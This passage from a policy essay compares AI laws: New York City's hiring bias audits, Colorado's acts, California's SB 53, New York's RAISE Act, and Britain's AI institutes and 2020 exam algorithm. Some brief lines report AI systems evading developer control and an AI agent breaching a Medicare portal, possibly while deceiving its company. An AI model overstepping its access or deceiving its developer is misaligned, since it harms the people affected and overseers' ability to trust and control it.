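The rules for general-purpose models were added late, which plausibly explains some of their weaknesses. Negotiators settled them in a final rush while three large member states resisted, and dropped the duty to evaluate every model in the last days. Much of the detail ended up in a voluntary code, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for formal standards to replace it.

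If legislators had started earlier, they would probably have written worse rules. The French draft of 2022 is the best evidence of what they would have written before ChatGPT. It mostly extended the requirements for hiring software to models that could do almost anything. Developers would have had to prove that their data suited every high-risk use, but they could have avoided this by adding a sentence to the instructions. The draft did not address whether a model could resist its operators or help someone build a weapon.

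The delay therefore seems to have produced rules that reflect a better understanding of advanced models but are somewhat weaker and focus less on discrimination. These rules also became enforceable before the ones the Commission had proposed first. By December 2026 the AI Office could fine the developer of a language model for failing to test it, but the EU could not yet fine a company under Article 10 for selling hiring software trained on badly unrepresentative data.

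## American bias audit laws and the separate laws for frontier models

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, and its cities and states have written most of the binding rules. New York City and Colorado passed laws about software that discriminates in decisions such as hiring. California and New York State later passed laws about frontier models that might escape their developers' control or help someone kill many people.

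### New York City's bias audits

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 on 10 November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software. The law, collected with its rules in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor does not need the city's approval, but must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the companies that did. Employers are responsible for meeting this requirement, although most lease these tools and cannot see the training data.

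The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, at least ten business days before doing so. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and for combinations of race and sex, which could reveal a gap like the one Gender Shades found for darker-skinned women.

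American regulators usually treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can publish the result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. New York City's rules include an invented example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

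If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss the effect of a strict cut-off, such as taking only the top five candidates, as Amazon reportedly wanted to do. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them.

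Local Law 144 adopted only part of the data framing. It treats discrimination as the harm, but its audit measures the tool's output, so the audit can detect a gap between groups whether the cause is the data, the target variable or the design. The law does not require anyone to look for the cause or improve the data.

### What the audits showed

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, searching as job seekers would and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

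The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit. Amazon's tool might have fallen outside the law, because recruiters reportedly never relied solely on it. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website has no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or is in breach. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

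The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients had a financial reason not to publish, because a bad ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fines.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so the share of all ratios below 0.8 can be much smaller. They also found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can hide a lower ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio is exactly 0.8. If it also rejected 50 women whose sex was not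 recorded, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would be about 0.53. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of extreme assumption for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

The law allows auditors to use invented test data when there are too few real applicants. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats people.

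The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible for the law. That department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

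Timko and Schmidt, who write for a firm that sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it mostly waited for complaints, which often failed to reach it.

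### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado tried to regulate discrimination itself as well as its disclosure. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of an AI system. It required developers of high-risk systems, and the companies that used them, to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

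Companies that used these systems would have had to assess each one's impact every year. Developers would have had to describe their training data and how they had checked it for bias. They would also have had to tell the attorney general within 90 days if they discovered that a system had discriminated. A company that met such requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. The presumption would have given companies a clear way to comply, but also a reason to concentrate on paperwork.

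The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before then, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers later postponed it to 30 June 2026 while they tried to agree on changes.

Meanwhile, the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the Trump administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress rejected. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's act, suggesting that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal outcomes for different groups.

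The conflict can be real, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. But changing the hospital score's target variable made the score fairer and better at finding sick people, so a duty to reduce discrimination can also make a model more accurate about what matters.

The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act in April 2026 (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before the 2024 act had taken effect. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described the replacement as having broad bipartisan support.

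The new act covers automated technology that uses personal data in consequential decisions. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes a shift from risk management and impact assessments towards disclosure and consumer rights. Those rights include meaningful human review, which is similar to the GDPR's right to human intervention. A review of one decision can easily miss a pattern of discrimination that an annual assessment might have found.

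The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In October 2026 Colorado's attorney general held a hearing on draft rules and said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise would not bind the attorney general, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. A focus on intentional violations would leave out most of the cases described so far, since Amazon and the designers of the hospital score apparently did not mean to discriminate.

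### One executive order for both concerns

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 dealt with both discrimination and the dangers of advanced models, as the October 2016 White House report had. Its civil rights section directed the attorney general to coordinate enforcement against algorithmic discrimination and other agencies to issue guidance on matters such as hiring by federal contractors and tenant screening. This section mostly helped agencies apply existing laws.

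The safety section imposed a new duty on private developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security and safety test results. The threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because such models might help someone design a pathogen. Here the kind of training data mattered as a sign of dangerous abilities rather than of bias.

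The order is evidence that attention to discrimination need not displace attention to advanced models, since the same officials worked on both. But the two had become separate enough that the order covered them in different sections and assigned them mostly to different agencies, and a developer reporting its safety tests to the Commerce Department did not have to include a bias audit.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty for developers. Some requirements for the government's own systems survived in a new form. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it.

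### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so in one of several ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. This definition would not cover a hiring model that unfairly rejected a million women.

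A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and a report each time it releases a new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines such incidents narrowly. OpenAI would probably not have had to report its agent's breach of the Medicare portal, which injured nobody, unless the agent had also deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

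New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the negotiated version dropped that ban. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker.

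| Law | What it regulates | What companies must disclose | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion | Audit results to the public, and notices to candidates | New York City's consumer and worker protection department | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | High-risk AI used in consequential decisions | Information for customers and consumers, and known discrimination to the state | Attorney general | Replaced before it took effect |
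| Colorado's 2026 act | Automated technology used in consequential decisions | Notices to consumers | Attorney general | Due in January 2027 |
| Biden's 2023 order (safety section) | Training of models above 10^26 operations | Training plans, security and test results to the government | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 53 | Frontier models and their developers | Safety frameworks and model reports to the public, and incidents to the state | Attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | In effect since January 2026 |
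| RAISE Act | Frontier models and their developers | Safety frameworks to the public, and incidents to the state | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Due in January 2027 |

### What the frontier laws borrowed

Documentation is the clearest example of frontier model law borrowing from work on bias. California's SB 53 lets a developer publish its report as part of a model card, a format that came from research on fairness. Colorado's 2024 act also named model cards as a way for developers to inform their customers. California did not need to copy this from Colorado, because AI companies were already publishing model cards.

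Other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. Colorado's annual impact assessment resembles SB 53's assessment of catastrophic risk, but the safety frameworks that AI companies had been writing since 2023 are a more likely model. Both laws also called for reports when something went wrong, as aviation and medical device rules had done for decades. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations came from Biden's order.

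Local Law 144's most distinctive requirement is an independent audit, but SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of the most powerful models, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Any future audit requirement would need to avoid the problems New York City had with random scores and missing data.

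Like Local Law 144, SB 53 sets no pass mark, and frontier developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 is stricter in that a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. Its coverage is also clearer. An employer can avoid Local Law 144 by giving a score slightly less weight. SB 53's coverage depends on a developer's revenue and use of computing power, which are harder to redefine, although outsiders may have to estimate them.

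Reports by state AI committees suggest that their members rarely considered the dangers SB 53 covers. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared 18 such reports with a database of research on AI's risks. Half the state reports and 17% of the research sources mentioned systems that work worse for some groups, which the state reports often attributed to biased training data. None of the state reports mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, but 48% of the research sources did.

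Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees reduced algorithmic bias to a matter of requiring risk assessments of models. The researchers objected that an assessment may not help if the data needed to improve a model do not exist, or if the inequality comes from the police or housing system that uses the model. State officials were therefore still using the data framing well after critics had shown its limits.

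The committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and 11 of the 18 named economic growth among their aims. They may have ignored loss of control because they gave little thought to risk in general, or because they found it implausible. It therefore does not follow that attention to bias displaced attention to other risks.

California's committee had published its report in 2023, but the state's frontier law, SB 53, drew on a separate group of experts whom Newsom asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047. That group looked for lessons in the history of the internet, tobacco and energy, including how companies had hidden what they knew about the harms of their products. The study included no committee report from New York. This suggests that the frontier laws were largely a new start, with different advisers and different concerns.

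New York, however, placed the RAISE Act's new office in a department that had already dealt with biased algorithms. The Department of Financial Services had questioned UnitedHealth about its hospital score and told insurers to test for bias. Lawmakers may have chosen the department for other reasons, since it also supervises large companies and enforces cybersecurity rules.

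## Britain: from a data ethics centre to an AI security institute

Britain founded the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to advise ministers on data and AI. In 2023 Britain set up a second body, the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models. New York instead gave its frontier law to a department that had already dealt with biased algorithms.

### A centre for data ethics

The proposal for a centre grew out of concern about data. In a 2017 report, the British Academy and the Royal Society, the national academies for the humanities and the sciences, argued for a new body to oversee how organisations use data. They later wrote that the government's plans "mirror many of the aspirations" in the report.

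The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport described those plans in its *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (June 2018). On fairness, the department warned that "biases embedded in the data can be reinforced and strengthened over time", and named no other cause of unfairness. But the centre's remit also covered who should pay when autonomous systems cause harm, and how far people should keep control over decisions.

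The centre's name reflected a view of AI as one way of using data. The government's reply to the consultation, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), referred to "data-enabled technologies", including AI. Officials also believed that the applications of AI often needed governing, rather than the technology itself. The European Commission's 2021 proposal rested on much the same belief. This belief did not suit general-purpose models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI announced three months after the government's reply.

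Ministers also drew on *AI in the UK*, which the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published in April 2018. The committee discussed machines more intelligent than people but, like the White House in 2016, gave such distant risks a low priority. It thought AI's real risks were more mundane, though still pressing, and warned against building the prejudices of the past into automated systems. But one of its five proposed principles was that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

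The centre could advise but not regulate. It began as a committee within the department, with an expert board and civil service staff, and its chair had to agree each year's work with the minister. The government promised to establish it in law later, and officials suggested it might then need the power to demand information. Some businesses complained that the plans focused too much on ethics, while some charities doubted that a body so close to industry could challenge bad practice.

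### The 2020 review of bias

The government gave the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation two early assignments, to study online targeting and bias in decisions made with algorithms. The centre's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* appeared on 27 November 2020 and covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government.

The centre thought perhaps the largest cause of bias in algorithms was existing human bias, which they encode. But it also blamed design, citing software that placed job adverts where they would get the most engagement for the money. Women cost more to reach, so the software showed the adverts more often to men. Human reviewers could also bring their own prejudices back into a decision. The centre found no clear evidence on whether algorithms were more or less biased than the people they replaced.

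The centre also found that organisations often lacked the data to check for bias, partly because they wrongly believed that data protection law stopped them from recording traits such as race. More data would help by letting them measure unequal results. The centre stressed that data scientists could not decide alone what counts as fair.

Its 17 recommendations included clearer guidance on equality law and more capacity for the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces that law. The strongest was to require public bodies to publish how they use algorithms in significant decisions about people. The government issued a standard form for this in 2021 and later told central departments to use it, through policy rather than law. The centre saw no need yet for a new regulator or primary legislation, though it said such legislation might become necessary.

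One of the review's three independent advisers, the head of the Institute for the Future of Work, supported its findings but argued in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* (2020) that it did not go far enough because its terms of reference were built on the "contested word 'bias'". She wanted an Accountability for Algorithms Act that would require organisations to assess how their systems affect equality and adjust them. The review did attribute bias to more than data, so she was objecting to the narrowness of its question.

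The centre had limited its review to biased decisions, leaving out "other forms of unfairness such as arbitrariness or unreasonableness". Three months earlier, hundreds of thousands of students had received grades from an algorithm whose main fault was one of these other forms of unfairness.

### The exam grades of August 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had to find another way to award A levels, the exams that largely decide university places. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method:

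1. Teachers estimated the grade each student would probably have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject.
2. A statistical model predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject. It used the school's past results, adjusted for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors.
3. Exam boards used the ranking to assign those grades to students.

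Suppose 20 students at a school take history. In past years, 10% of its history students got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D, and this year's group had similar earlier results. Under the model, the group would get about two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If the teachers thought five students deserved an A, three of them would get a B. Nobody could get an A*, the top grade, however good they were.

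The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.26%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Most reductions were by one grade, but Schools Week (2020) reported that 3.3% of grades fell by two. The Department for Education (2020) objected to the word "downgrading" and called the process standardisation.

There was a case for standardising teachers' estimates. Unadjusted, they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a student with a strict teacher would have lost out to an equally good student with a lenient one. Ministers had also asked for grades to follow a similar pattern to other years.

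The historical records accurately showed what the schools had achieved. Byline Times (2020) accused Roger Taylor, who chaired both Ofqual and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, of ignoring his own advice about "biases in underlying datasets". That criticism is partly fair, because past results reflect inequalities between schools. But correcting for those inequalities would not have solved the main problem, which was that the model limited a student's grade according to how other students had done in earlier years. It would have done this even if every school had had the same past results.

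Ofqual had tested for bias and found no evidence that the process had introduced any. Its *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that the adjustments were similar across social groups overall, though the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off students at A and A* and for poorer students at lower grades. But the model's design did favour schools with small classes, many of them private, because it gave more weight to teachers' generous estimates where few students took a subject.

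All four parts of the United Kingdom had used statistical models to set grades and then abandoned them. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) confirmed that gaps between groups had not widened in any of the four, but found that officials had mostly checked results for groups and done little to review individual grades before releasing them. Doctors at the American hospital had the opposite problem, because they saw individual patients but not the overall pattern.

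On 17 August 2020, four days after students received their A-level results, Ofqual announced that they could have the grades their teachers had given them if these were higher (AQA, *Summer results*, 2020). A school's past results no longer limited its students' grades, but students with generous teachers again had an advantage.

The next year Taylor said, "The error was what we asked the algorithm to do," according to the Centre for Progressive Policy's *Ex head of Ofqual argues failure to learn lessons of 2020 algorithm* (2021). He had an interest in defending the model, but the bias tests support him. Sir Jon Coles later told the official pandemic inquiry that he had warned the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, of "serious unfairness" in the plan. According to Tes, Coles said Williamson had replied that it was too late to change course, but Williamson did not recall saying this.

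### From taskforce to safety institute

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned about the race to build superintelligent AI, became its chair. The government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

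The new institute's concerns included chemical and biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Meyer (2025) writes that it also focused partly on bias and misinformation. The institute's original aim, as quoted in eWeek, was to "explore all the risks", including social harms.

The older centre was shrinking by then. The government ended the centre's advisory board in September 2023 and renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024, dropping both "data" and "ethics". The centre never received the legal status that ministers had promised in 2018.

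| | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | AI Safety Institute, later AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | "Modest", according to people who answered the consultation | £100 million for the taskforce from which it grew |
| Staff | Civil servants, advised by an expert board | Civil servants, including many technical specialists hired from outside government |
| Usual method | Interviews, polls, calls for evidence and commissioned research | Experiments on models |
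| Access to companies' models | No right of access | Early access by agreement with developers |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |

The institute's access to models was the biggest practical difference. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release. But this access depends on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can legally demand information from developers.

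There is little sign that the data ethics centre supplied the taskforce's staff or methods. The taskforce had its own chair and money, and it recruited people who could run experiments on models, a skill the centre's reviews had not required. Some civil servants may have moved between the two, since both belonged to the same department from 2023. Their mandates overlapped only on bias and other social harms, for about fifteen months.

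### Security without bias

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also set up a team to work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, beginning with child sexual abuse images.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and matched what the public expected of it. He wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over 18 months, and argued that economic growth depended on security. The institute would continue to study dangers from the models themselves as well as from their misuse.

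According to Fortune (2025), Hogarth insisted that the focus had been on security "from the start". The institute's published aims had included bias, though security may have been its priority. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* noted a similar tension between Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" and his department's announcement. Critics of the announcement included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI.

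Kyle had cited the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its warning that models might themselves become dangerous. A critic quoted by UKAuthority pointed out that the same review treats bias and discrimination as well-established harms. The AI Now Institute (2025) was concerned instead that the AI Security Institute's partnership with a defence laboratory would encourage the military to use frontier models with serious security weaknesses.

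The UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to both Houses, describes the work the institute would leave to others as "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". There is a good argument for that division, because security researchers have no special authority to settle a political question. But measuring whether a model treats two groups differently is a technical task, and the institute, unlike the equality regulator, has an arrangement to examine models before release. The government could have let the institute run the tests and left the judgement to others.

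### Who handles bias now

Kyle assigned the work on bias to two programmes in his own department. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition to find ways to reduce discrimination. The older centre had launched it in 2023 with up to £400,000. The other programme covered AI assurance, the testing and certification of AI systems, often by private firms. The government has since promised an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. Neither programme can order a company to change a biased system.

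The power to do that remains with existing regulators, such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the data protection authority, as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had recommended in 2020. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but no single body co-ordinates their work, which leaves some people without redress. The committee heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It also objected that developers can pass legal responsibility to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find or prevent the harm.

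## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares eight cases from the United States, the European Union and Britain. The "official cause" is the explanation that the responsible government, court, regulator or company gave.

| Case | Harm | Official cause | Cause the evidence supports | Remedy | What the remedy left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House reports, 2016 | Discrimination in credit, jobs, colleges and criminal justice | Flawed data and flawed design | Both | Research on auditing, and ways to correct data and appeal | Any plan for advanced AI beyond research and monitoring |
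| COMPAS, 2016 | More false alarms about Black defendants than white ones | None, though the court noted a dispute about race | Unequal arrest rates combined with imperfect prediction, and arrests as a stand-in for crime | Written warnings, and limits on how judges use scores | The unequal error rates |
| Hospital risk score, 2019 | Less extra care for Black patients than for equally sick white patients | Past spending as a measure of need | The same | A target that combines health and cost | Whether saving money should decide who gets care |
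| Face analysis, from 2018 | More errors for darker-skinned women, and wrongful arrests | Mainly unbalanced training photos | Unbalanced photos, along with design, photo quality and police practice | More balanced datasets, and bans or limits in some places | Accurate surveillance, where no ban applies |
| EU proposal on high-risk AI, 2021 | Discrimination and threats to safety | Data and design, with more stress on data | Data, target variables and design | Article 10 on data, with duties on oversight and accuracy | General-purpose models |
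| Large language models, 2019 to 2021 | Biased text, fake news and other misuse | Biased data and malicious users | Both, along with abilities that grew with size | Staged release, model cards, and US reports on foreign fakes | What a model might do with tools |
| New York City's hiring law, 2021 | Discrimination in hiring | None, because auditors measure only results | Varies by tool | Published yearly audits | Tools that employers say the law does not cover |
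| England's exam grades, 2020 | Grades that depended on how earlier students had done | The task that officials set the algorithm | The same | Teachers' own grades, where higher | Differences between strict and generous teachers |

Discrimination was the main harm in six of the eight cases, all except language models and the exam grades. But flawed data was the main official explanation in only two, face analysis and the EU proposal. The belief that AI discriminates therefore spread much further than the belief that flawed data is the cause.

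The evidence for blaming the data is strongest in face analysis. In the hospital and exam cases, the records were largely accurate, and the problem was what people had asked the software to calculate.

Several of these cases are famous because they involved bias, so they cannot show how common concern about bias was in AI policy as a whole.

### What reviews of ethics guidelines counted

By 2019 companies, governments and campaign groups had published dozens of sets of principles for AI, and researchers were starting to catalogue their contents. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents under eleven principles. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 36 prominent documents. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) listed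 32 frameworks and marked which ones mentioned fairness and safety.

| Subject | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues | Toreini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 68 of 84 (81%) | 100% | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Safety | 60 of 84 (71%), as part of "non-maleficence" | 81% | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Human control of technology | No separate count | 69% | No separate count |

Fairness ranked first in all three columns, but not by much. In the largest sample, 68 of the 84 documents covered fairness and 60 covered non-maleficence, so at least 44 covered both. The overlap should have been smaller if attention to fairness had displaced safety in these guidelines.

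But the categories are too broad to settle the matter. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents mostly understood harm as discrimination, invasion of privacy or bodily injury, so a guideline could count towards "safety" by warning against discrimination. Their category of "freedom and autonomy", which 34 documents mentioned, concerns the autonomy of people rather than machines. Human control, as Toreini and colleagues describe Fjeld's category, includes opting out of automated decisions and having a person review them. These rights protect people affected by decisions such as a loan refusal, but they would not help anyone stop a runaway system.

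A count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a chapter. For example, it would treat both the draft and final guidelines of the European expert group as covering human oversight, although only the draft had a separate requirement on autonomy.

The totals also do not show which causes of unfairness the documents identified. Jobin and colleagues cite ten of the 84 documents for advice to gather accurate, complete and diverse data. They may not have cited every example, but ten is far fewer than the 68 that mentioned fairness or justice. Other documents proposed testing, rights of appeal, stronger laws or a more diverse workforce.

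Finally, guidelines lack the force of law. In the same sample, 24 documents mainly addressed the issuer's own members or employees. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a review of 200 documents, found that most were non-binding and contained little about practical application. Ienca and Vayena (2020) extended the earlier review to 116 documents for the Council of Europe and still found no principle common to all of them. These reviews are good evidence of what organisations thought they ought to mention, but much weaker evidence of where governments spent money or which rules they enforced.

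### Who promoted the focus on discrimination and data

Civil rights groups pressed the issue of discrimination because they could point to documented harms and existing laws. Journalists supplied some of the best evidence. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) credits reporters with helping to expose both COMPAS and the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It also cites a 2018 British study which found that left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination, bias and privacy, while right-leaning ones stressed economics and national security. A later study of headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong divide.

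Data protection authorities had staff and legal powers before most governments had an AI policy. Any harm that involved personal data fell at least partly within their remit, and in 2018 their international conference issued a declaration on ethics and data protection in AI. The authorities asked for more than better datasets. Jobin and colleagues found that they particularly favoured audits, which can detect unfair results even when the data is not the cause.

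Researchers could measure bias. Anyone could recalculate the COMPAS error rates from ProPublica's files, and a benchmark of 1,270 faces publicly exposed bias in the products of three large companies. In 2016 nobody could run a comparable test for loss of control, because no system could plausibly escape human control. Young researchers therefore had a practical reason to work on bias even if they found advanced AI more worrying.

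Technology companies published software for finding and reducing bias. IBM released a free package called AI Fairness 360 in 2018. One of its methods, reweighing, changes how much each training example counts:

weight = number of people expected if the outcome were unrelated to sex ÷ actual number

Suppose a company hired 30 of the 50 men and 10 of the 50 women in its records. It hired 40% of applicants overall, so it would have hired 20 women if sex had made no difference. Each woman it hired gets a weight of 20 ÷ 10, or 2, and each man it hired gets 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. Rejected women get 0.75 and rejected men get 1.5. With these weights, men and women both have a 40% hiring rate in the training data.

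Reweighing fits the data framing well. It corrects the examples but assumes that past hiring decisions are the right thing to predict. But only four of the nine methods in IBM's original package changed the data. Two changed the training and three changed the model's output. Google's What-If Tool, also from 2018, let users try different cut-offs for different groups and see how the errors changed.

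These tools gave companies a way to repair a product without asking whether they should sell it. Jobin and colleagues found that technical solutions came mostly from the private sector, which also wrote much less about "discrimination" than about "fairness" and "bias". Discrimination is a legal wrong, so companies may have avoided the word out of caution about lawsuits. Treating bias as a technical problem seems to have been convenient for companies, but this does not prove that they did it for that reason.

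Many of the strongest critics of discriminatory AI rejected the idea that data was the main cause of discrimination. Balayn and Gürses wrote their critique of debiasing for a network of digital rights groups. Computer Weekly's *AI cannot be regulated by technical measures alone* quotes their conclusion that policymakers should stop advocating debiasing "as the sole response to discriminatory AI". They wanted governments to be able to limit, prohibit or halt harmful systems, including those already in use. Gebru, who had helped document the errors in face analysis, told LeCun that dataset bias was not the whole explanation.

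Partnership on AI took this view even though its founders include large technology companies. Its paper *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* uses the example of risk scores for people awaiting trial. It argues that holding someone without bail because of statistical correlations departs from normal legal standards, but that most of the debate has been about how biased the predictions are. Collecting more data on defendants' race might make this imbalance worse by drawing attention to bias, a problem that looks solvable.

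The plainest statements that data causes bias came from outside the campaigns against discrimination. They include remarks by LeCun and Schroepfer at Facebook, the European expert group's first draft, and the British government's 2018 consultation. These few statements cannot establish what companies and officials generally believed, and Hooker argued the opposite while working at Google. But they do show that campaigning against discrimination and blaming data were separate positions, often held by different people.

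### Did the focus on data displace other concerns?

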